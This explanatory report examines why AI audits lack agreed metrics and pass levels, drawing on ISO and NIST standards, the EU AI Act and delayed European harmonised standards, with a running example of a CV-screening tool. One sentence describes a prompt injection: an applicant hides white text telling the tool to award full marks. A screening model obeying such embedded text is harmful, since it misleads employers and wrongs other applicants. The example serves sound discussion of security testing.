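# Why AI Audits Lack Agreed Benchmarks for Accuracy, Fairness, Robustness and Security

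## What an audit needs and what AI auditors lack

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against requirements fixed beforehand. It ends in a stated conclusion, such as that a hiring tool meets a city's rules on discrimination. Demand for audits by outsiders is growing. Several laws already call for them, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the US president and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

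AI auditors have no accepted standard for judging whether a system is accurate, fair, robust and secure. Researchers have published many tests and formulas for each of these qualities, but developers, auditors and regulators have not agreed which ones an auditor should use or what score is good enough.

### The parts of an audit

The usual vocabulary for audits comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. The auditor examines a subject and compares the evidence with audit criteria, which are requirements such as those in a law, a contract, an industry standard or a company's own policy. The evidence must be relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The comparison produces findings, and the auditor considers all of them to reach an overall conclusion.

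In an audit of a company's yearly accounts, the subject is the set of financial statements. The criteria are accounting rules, which determine when a sale counts as revenue and how to value unsold stock. Separate auditing standards cover how to gather evidence, for example by sampling invoices or asking a bank to confirm a balance. The conclusion is an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to influence someone who relies on them. Two firms that audit the same books should roughly agree. ISO gives a purpose of its auditing principles as enabling auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and such agreement is a fair test of whether a field has usable criteria.

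An employer that receives thousands of CVs a year might use a tool to screen job applicants. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads only those above 70.

| Part of the audit | Company accounts | Applicant-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Financial statements for one year | The model, the product around it, or the employer's whole hiring process |
| Criteria | Accounting rules | No common set of metrics and pass levels |
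| Rules for evidence | Auditing standards | Largely the auditor's own method |
| Conclusion | Opinion on material misstatement | Anything from pass or fail to a page of figures |

Even the need in the first row is hard to meet. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring product that spreads its ranked candidates over several pages. Recruiters are far more likely to contact people on the first page, so an auditor who tests only the scoring model would miss the bias that the page breaks add. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. In aerospace, by contrast, a requirement on the whole aircraft system must be tested on the whole system.

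Auditors can get evidence in two ways, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment and indirect verification. In direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification, the developer runs them and gives the results to the auditor, who checks that the work was sound, perhaps by watching someone repeat a calculation. Indirect verification is cheaper for a firm with hundreds of algorithms, and it spares auditors from judging tests they ran themselves, but it carries more risk that they will approve the results without proper scrutiny. Lam and colleagues, who all have ties to the audit firm BABL AI, based their own procedure on indirect verification.

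### Two meanings of "benchmark"

Much of the argument over AI audits confuses two meanings of "benchmark". Machine-learning researchers use the word for a test benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, is one example. Auditors and lawyers often use it for an audit criterion, which is a requirement the system has to meet. The software trade group BSA used it in this second sense when it warned that "different audits may measure against different benchmarks", as quoted in *Role of Standards* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Because of the two meanings, it can be true both that AI has hundreds of benchmarks and that it has none.

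A score on a test benchmark shows that one system did better than another on those tasks. It does not tell an employer whether 82% is enough to let a tool reject people. To turn a test into a criterion, someone has to fix four things. For the screening tool they might look like this:

- a metric, the formula that turns results into a number: the share of applicants whom the tool sorts the same way as a panel of experienced recruiters;
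- test data: 2,000 past applications for similar jobs, with the panel's verdicts;
- a test procedure: run the version now in use, on the files as applicants uploaded them, and count an unreadable file as an error;
- a pass level: 90%.

If any of the four is left open, one competent auditor can pass a tool that another fails. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives nearly the same list, asking every audit to state what it measures, how, under what conditions, and what result is acceptable. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) catalogues ways that accuracy claims fall short. Sometimes the metric does not suit the system, as when a developer applies an error measure for numerical forecasts to a program that writes text. Some developers measure something but set no absolute threshold, and "better than baseline" does not count as one. Others test only in the laboratory or stop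 measuring once the system is live.

The procedure also has to account for chance. Suppose the auditor checks 100 applications and requires at least 90 correct answers. A tool that is right about exactly 90% of all applicants will still fail roughly four times in ten by chance, and a tool that is right about only 85% will pass about one time in ten. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test for this reason. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the tool complies, and abandons it only if the evidence against it passes a threshold. The threshold determines how often the audit will fail a good system or pass a bad one. Deciding which mistake is worse is a matter of law and policy, much like deciding who bears the burden of proof in court.

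Of the four ingredients, the pass level is the hardest to come by. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from the systems it classes as high-risk. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the Act neither specifies that level nor explains how to work it out, and that science offers no general consensus on acceptable error rates across fields. One response is to have the company name its own number and then check the number. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes this rule for robustness:

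$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documents, $\delta$ is the largest drop it declares tolerable, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum for the field. If a vendor claimed 95%, allows a drop of 3 points and faces a floor of 90%, the tool must reach 92%. An auditor could apply this rule now if the floor were known, but the floor is supposed to come from a published test benchmark or from a European standard "once available". Without it, a vendor that claims a low pass rate only has to meet a low threshold, so the rule still depends mostly on agreement about $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ that does not yet exist.

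### Accuracy, fairness, robustness and security

*Accuracy* is how often a system's outputs are right. For the screening tool, it is the share of applicants sorted correctly. Measuring it requires knowing which applicants deserved an interview.

*Fairness* concerns whether the system treats groups of people differently without good reason. An auditor might compare how often women and men get through, or how often the tool rejects qualified women and qualified men.

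*Robustness* is the degree to which performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A CV should get the same score whether it has one column or two, and whichever date format it uses.

*Security* is the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to subvert the system or extract something from it. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page instructing the tool to award full marks.

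The properties overlap in practice. If the tool misreads CV layouts common in one country, it has a robustness fault that may show up as a fairness fault, and an auditor has to decide where to report it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls for explicit definitions partly to distinguish robustness from fairness, safety and privacy.

Each word also covers many possible measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests for AI, found "accuracy" used for how well a moderation filter sorts prompts, how well a model gives short factual answers, and how well it follows explicit rules. All three scores divide correct answers by total answers, but they measure different things, so nobody can sensibly compare them.

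Fairness has the same problem within a single audit. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 500 men and 500 women apply and the tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women to a recruiter, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If the employer then hires 20 men and 18 women, the rates are 4% and 3.6%, and the ratio is 0.90. Both ratios are correct. Lam and colleagues faced this choice between interview rates and hiring rates when they wrote criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools. Their criteria require the company to justify its choice to an auditor who knows the subject. The company must also disclose impact ratios for every disfavoured group, but the criterion doesn't set a ratio at which the tool fails.

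### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In an internal or first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or pays someone to do it, as when the vendor's own staff test the screening tool. In a second-party audit, the customer or someone the customer commissions examines the organisation. For example, an employer might send a consultant to check the tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body that neither built the system nor uses it, such as a certification firm or a regulator, does the examination.

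Cen and Alur define "third party" more narrowly, as an auditor the company did not hire, such as a government agency, journalist or non-profit. They call an auditor hired by the company "external". Lam and colleagues allow the company to pay a third-party auditor if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, because financial auditors work on those terms too. The wider definition is more useful for AI because developers often pay for their audits, but readers of any "third-party" report should find out who paid.

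NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) judged companies' own evaluations to be more mature than independent ones, but still insufficient, because firms may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. It added that independent audits will need criteria for the auditors as well as for the audits. Criteria for auditors are missing too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with work of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does omit these definitions.

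Policymakers also haven't settled on what sort of body should audit AI systems. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, lists proposals for audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. A benchmark that suits audits of particular uses may be useless to assessors working inside AI companies.

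### What is missing, and for whom

In March 2024, NTIA published its conclusions from public comments on how to hold AI developers to account. The commenters wanted standards and benchmarks for nearly everything an auditor might examine. These included how to rank AI risks and which risks are acceptable, the performance of models, "including for fairness, accuracy, robustness, reproducibility, and explainability", and security. Commenters also wanted standards for the quality and origin of data, internal controls, the involvement of affected people, documentation, and the testing and monitoring of systems. NTIA called the lack of consensus technical standards a barrier to assurance, perhaps most of all for the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

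Without agreed benchmarks, a vendor cannot know in advance whether its tool will pass an audit. The employer who buys the tool cannot compare one vendor's clean report with another's, and a regulator cannot tell whether two audits under the same law were equally strict. Rejected applicants, who never see the test, have to trust that somebody chose a demanding one. Lam and colleagues note that auditors also risk liability for false assurance when they lack standard practices. For that reason, one commenter advised NTIA to keep AI audits as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, but auditors can do this only where someone has already written the questions.

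Benchmarks are missing partly because standards bodies are often reluctant to set the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and prefer to publish only ways of measuring it. This keeps a standard usable as the technology changes, but NTIA observed that it also means nobody can infer from compliance that a company has managed its risks acceptably. The Center for Democracy and Technology had told the agency, for example, that a standard for bias audits may have to state how much a system's performance can vary between racial groups before the system counts as biased. Engineers can measure that variation, but how much to permit is a political and moral decision that technical committees are poorly placed to make.

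Two and a half years later, there is more activity but not much more agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Going pro* (2025) that AI assurance was still fragmented and "largely ad hoc". Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. These contained more than 28 distinct approaches, and 65.5% of the 58 proposed or theorised about an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024 and excluded ISO's own standards, so their count is evidence about the research literature up to then, not the whole market in 2026.

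The Center for Democracy and Technology published the most recent general assessment, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, in September 2026. It says that after years of work by universities, companies, governments and campaign groups, evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain "notoriously difficult to construct", and there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. This is an advocacy group's opinion, not the result of a new experiment. But it identifies a problem that a committee could not solve by choosing a test and a score, because the test might not measure the quality it is named after.

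## What published standards and frameworks specify

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee on AI standards. As of July 2026, it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The committee's European counterpart had published 18 documents and was working on 35.

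A standard can specify a process for the developer to follow, which metrics to use, a procedure for running tests, or a pass level. Most of the main standards and frameworks specify a process, and several describe metrics or test methods, but none sets a general pass level for accuracy, fairness, robustness or security.

In the table, NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement institute. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. "EN" marks a finished European standard, and "prEN" marks a draft.

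| Document | Process | Metrics | Test procedure | Pass level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | User chooses | User chooses | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Yes, for benchmark tests | User chooses | Good practice | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes, for certifiers | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | No | A menu | In part | No |
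| ISO/IEC 24029 series | In part | In part | A choice of methods | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 and TS 12791 | In part | A menu | In part | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | In part | Repeated outside tests | No common failure rate |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Provider declares its own | No | "Appropriate", without a number |
| EN 18286 | Yes | No | No | No |
| prEN 18228 | Yes | Provider sets criteria | No | No |
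| prEN 18282 | Yes | In part | Types of security test | No number in its published scope |

### NIST's framework and its guidance on testing

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern (assign responsibilities and write policies), Map (establish what the system is for and whom it could harm), Measure (choose metrics and test) and Manage (act on the results).

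Measure is the function closest to an auditor's work. It covers qualities including reliability, security and fairness, and calls for tests in conditions similar to actual use. An auditor of the applicant-screening tool could check whether the vendor had chosen an accuracy metric, recorded its reasons and tested the tool on realistic CVs. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so its users must set the pass level themselves. NIST also listed the lack of consensus on measurement methods as a difficulty in managing AI risk.

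In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These edits would change which harms the framework mentions, but would not set a score that a system must reach to pass an audit.

NIST's more recent documents deal with how to test AI. In July 2025 it released an outline for a standard on AI testing and evaluation, as part of a programme in which it writes early texts for standards bodies to develop. NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It describes how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose a suitable benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. Two evaluators who followed it would document their work in similar ways but could still choose different benchmarks.

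A companion report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. Suppose the screening tool sorts 90% of 2,000 past applications correctly. If those were a random sample of all the applications the tool will process, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. If they all came from one employer in one year, that margin would understate the uncertainty about the tool's accuracy for other employers.

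### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It governs how an organisation runs its processes and sets no level of performance for its products. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. One of these controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for doing so.

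For example, two vendors of screening tools might set different rules for release. Vendor A requires at least 95% agreement with a panel of recruiters, and vendor B requires at least 80%. If both run the test, file the results and follow their own rule, both can hold a valid certificate, although B's tool may make four times as many errors. But if A releases a version that scored 93% without any recorded approval, the auditor can raise a finding against A, even though its tool is still much better than B's.

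A 42001 certificate shows that an outside body examined the company's system for managing AI and found that it met the standard. It gives no information about a model's error rate. The certificate still has some value to a buyer, since a company with no test records probably doesn't know its model's error rate. Its scope matters too, because it may cover only part of the company. To learn how often the tool is wrong, the buyer has to ask for the test results, the metric used and the data behind them.

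ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify against 42001, including how competent their auditors must be and how much time they must spend. This partly fills the gap that Desai complained of, but only for management-system audits, and a certifier can meet every requirement without running a model.

The European Commission ruled ISO 42001 unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman in early 2026, it cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall aim. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a vendor could reasonably rate a wrongly rejected applicant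 as a small risk to its business, even though the harm to the applicant may be serious.

### ISO/IEC documents on measurement

Other ISO/IEC documents deal with measurement directly, but only some types can contain requirements. International standards and technical specifications (TS) can, though ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. A technical report (TR) contains only information, so nobody can certify that a product complies with one.

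ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers classification, or sorting items into categories. It explains how to calculate and report measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of selected items that belong in the category) and recall (the share of items in the category that the system finds). If 100 of 1,000 job applicants deserve an interview, and a screening tool selects 140 applicants, including 80 of the deserving ones, its accuracy is 92%, recall 80% and precision 57%. An auditor who follows the specification will calculate all three correctly, but someone still has to decide which one matters and how high it should be. The ISO/IEC committee is preparing a full standard under the same number, which will also cover regression, clustering and recommendation. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

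The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in a defined range. For the screening tool, an engineer might prove that changing an applicant's length of experience by up to one month never moves the score by more than two points. Such a proof covers cases that no tester would think to try, but the engineer chooses the one month and the two points, and a weaker claim is easier to prove.

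ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, such as comparing selection rates or error rates between groups. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers methods for reducing unwanted bias in classification and regression. An auditor can use the two documents to check that a developer considered the usual causes and remedies. Neither specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

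Procedures may become more uniform as new standards are finished. The same data sheet lists a series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119), a standard on evaluating language systems (23282) and a framework for designing certification schemes (42007), all unfinished in July 2026.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification of AI agents to insurance, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Unlike 42001, it calls for outside testers to examine the product repeatedly, including for harmful outputs, invented answers and resistance to attack. An AIUC-1 audit can therefore include evidence of how an agent behaved as well as how the company is run.

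In 2026, AIUC-1 was paired with SOC 2, an examination that many business customers already demand from software suppliers. In SOC 2, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over other matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria. The pairing puts AI controls into a report that buyers already know, prepared under professional rules on evidence and independence. The opinion covers whether the company designed and operated suitable controls, so it can confirm that a company tests its agent for invented answers every quarter even if the agent gives many of them.

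### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than these documents by making accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity legal requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. An auditor can check this declaration, much like the vendor's claimed pass rate in the rule from *Governance-as-Code*, but the provider can still choose a flattering metric.

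For robustness, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. Under the article, backup plans and redundant components are possible ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into its later inputs.

For cybersecurity, the article requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, which corrupts training data; model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components; adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err; and confidentiality attacks, which extract information from a model. Defences must suit the circumstances and the risks, so again the provider has no numerical threshold to meet.

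Article 15 does not set a required level of fairness. The Act deals with bias mainly in Article 10, on data, which requires providers to look for biases that could harm people's rights and to take measures against them. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose if nothing else would work. Among other conditions, other parties may not access those data. Read strictly, this could prevent outside auditors from calculating error rates by ethnic group themselves, so that they could only check the provider's calculations.

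Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass level. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. An auditor can therefore fail a provider that has no threshold, or that chose one after seeing the results. But whether a particular threshold is suitable, such as 80% for a hiring tool, remains a matter of judgement.

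The lawmakers knew that the measurements were missing, so Article 15 instructs the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies and to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". The instruction has no deadline and does not require the Commission to adopt a benchmark or to make anyone use one.

Most providers will not need a third-party audit either, because the Act lets them assess their own systems for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already require outside approval. Even a notified body needs criteria to assess a system against, and European lawmakers expected technical standards to provide them.

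### How a harmonised standard works

EU product laws usually state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. For AI, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment on it. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

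The citation has a legal effect called presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, a product that complies with a cited standard is presumed to meet the law's corresponding requirements, and public authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider may comply with the law in another way, but must then demonstrate compliance itself.

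If a standard contains pass levels, a market authority can test the screening tool and compare its score with them. If the standard only requires the provider to set a level and justify it, a provider that chose a low level and documented it well could still claim the presumption, and the authority would have to show what was wrong with the justification.

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the criteria for reviewing drafts that it described in its reply to the Ombudsman, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. A standard that met these criteria would give auditors much of what they lack. When officials applied the criteria to all the drafts in February 2025, they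 found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

### Where the European standards stand

Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in a decision that took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the others as still in development.

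| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Numerical pass levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published and cited | None |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development | None; providers set their own criteria |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development | Subject is not performance |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating accuracy in computer vision | In development | Open until publication |
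| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development; open for comment from May 2026 | None in its published scope |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development | Open until publication |

EN 18286 gives providers a recognised route to compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which may well be a large step for their legal departments. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything". The standard covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, so it helps an auditor in the same way as ISO/IEC 42001, but it uses the Act's idea of risk instead of ISO's. Complying with it gives a provider no presumption about the accuracy of its tool.

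The draft standard on risk management requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. The standard has to cover hiring tools, exam scoring and medical devices, and no single number would suit them all, but the omission leaves the company under audit to decide how much risk is acceptable.

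The July 2026 list no longer includes a European draft on accuracy and robustness in general. An earlier list from Portail Qualité gave the second part of prEN 18229 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the three parts now listed cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The work may continue under another number, since the list includes only the major items. The closest listed draft, prEN 18281, deals with computer vision and would not apply to a tool that reads CVs.

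The cybersecurity draft is the most concrete. iTeh's *prEN 18282* reproduces its scope, introduction and table of contents. For each type of attack in Article 15, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. A separate chapter on testing has clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, how much the tester should assume the attacker knows, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The scope refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

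One clause is titled "Acceptance criteria", but it is very short. Four other headings start on the same page, which leaves little room for pass levels by type of system and attack. Under the introduction, providers may also replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" with alternatives if they justify the alternatives in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences age quickly, but two assessors could disagree about the same justification. CEN plans to publish the text in January 2027, and it may still change before then.

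The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions for such systems counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. An auditor checking the cybersecurity of such a system would look first to the Cyber Resilience Act and its standards.

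### Missed deadlines and the fast track

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the technical boards of both bodies adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also shortened the approval procedure. Normally, national bodies vote and comment on a draft in a public enquiry, and a revised text then goes to a Formal Vote. Under the fast track, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the Formal Vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard.

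The objections concern consensus and quality. A standard gets its authority from agreement among many parties, but a small group now writes the text and the rest will mostly react to it. A badly chosen metric spotted during the enquiry may still be published, and the Commission could give that version legal effect before a second edition corrects it. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups still see each draft and can comment before the enquiry, that the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the measure is exceptional and temporary. They had also consulted organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. These safeguards are reasonable, but they don't restore the final vote on a corrected text.

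The standards were meant to be available by the last quarter of 2026. One was available by then, but the cybersecurity standard is planned for a later date.

Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives as one reason that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore sell today's screening tool to private employers for years without ever having to meet Article 15.

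The new dates are fixed, so the duties begin whether or not the standards are ready. EN 18286 was cited about three months after adoption. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and moves at the same speed, providers of hiring tools will have about eight months to apply it. They could have less, because a technical standard may well need a longer review than a management standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also applies to missing standards, because the delay won't produce a pass level unless someone uses it to agree on one.

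As a fallback, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. It said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. It could also issue guidance in the meantime, which would help providers but would not carry the presumption.

### Who sets the standards

The pass level for a hiring tool determines how many people it may wrongly reject, so it matters who sets it. National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within participating organisations, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who else attended or whom they work for.

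Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, and that the public should therefore see minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations. It also alleged that a few large companies dominate the work.

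The Commission disputed this. It cited a questionnaire according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, and added that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. The questionnaire is weak evidence either way, because outsiders cannot access the platform that holds its results, the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations, and an "independent" expert may have clients in the industry. On openness, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the duty to disclose does not cover drafts and minutes.

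In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the process. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting on what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

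The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC. For now, outsiders can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but they cannot follow the discussions in which the committee decides whether to include a number.

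## Mathematical limits on a single accuracy or fairness score

The standards described so far do not set a pass level. To set one, a committee would first have to choose a measure, because a tool can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. Researchers have also proved that some fairness measures cannot all be equal between two groups, except in special cases.

### Measuring accuracy

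Suppose the applicant-screening tool either selects an applicant or rejects them, and a reliable panel has decided who is qualified. Auditors could then use several measures:

- *Sensitivity*, or the true positive rate (TPR), is another name for recall, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it wrongly rejects.
- *Specificity* is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share it wrongly selects.
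- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is another name for precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- *Calibration* applies to tools that give each applicant a probability. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the applicants it rates as 70% likely to be qualified really are.

People often confuse sensitivity with predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive for about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. The probability that a patient with a positive result has cancer also depends on how common the disease is and how often healthy people test positive, so the 86% figure alone doesn't show that such a patient almost certainly has cancer.

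The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait being tested for. Suppose two employers each receive 1,000 applications and screen them with the same tool, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Half of the first employer's applicants are qualified for the job, while only 2% of the second employer's applicants are qualified for its specialist post.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% |
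|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 450 | 18 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 98 |
| Accuracy of the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | 50% | 98% |

The tool sorts 900 of the 1,000 applicants correctly in both cases. But 90% of the people it selects for the first employer are qualified, compared with about 15.5% for the second. The second employer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting everyone, but the post would stay unfilled.

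Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* warns against comparing tests by their predictive values unless the populations had the same base rate. Sensitivity and specificity are easier to compare. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, although they can shift with the choice of patients. They may well shift for a hiring tool too, because unqualified applicants for a specialist post could be harder to spot.

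A standard could therefore set minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity, but a recruiter would still not know how likely a selected applicant is to be qualified. A minimum PPV would put a lower limit on that probability, but only for a stated proportion of qualified applicants in the pool.

The relative harm of different errors also matters. Suppose missing one qualified applicant is as bad for the second employer as reading $k$ unsuitable CVs, where $k$ is a number that test data cannot provide. The tool makes 98 false positives and 2 false negatives, for a total loss of $98 + 2k$. Rejecting everyone produces 20 false negatives, for a loss of $20k$. The tool is the better choice if $k$ is above about 5.4, even though its accuracy is eight points lower.

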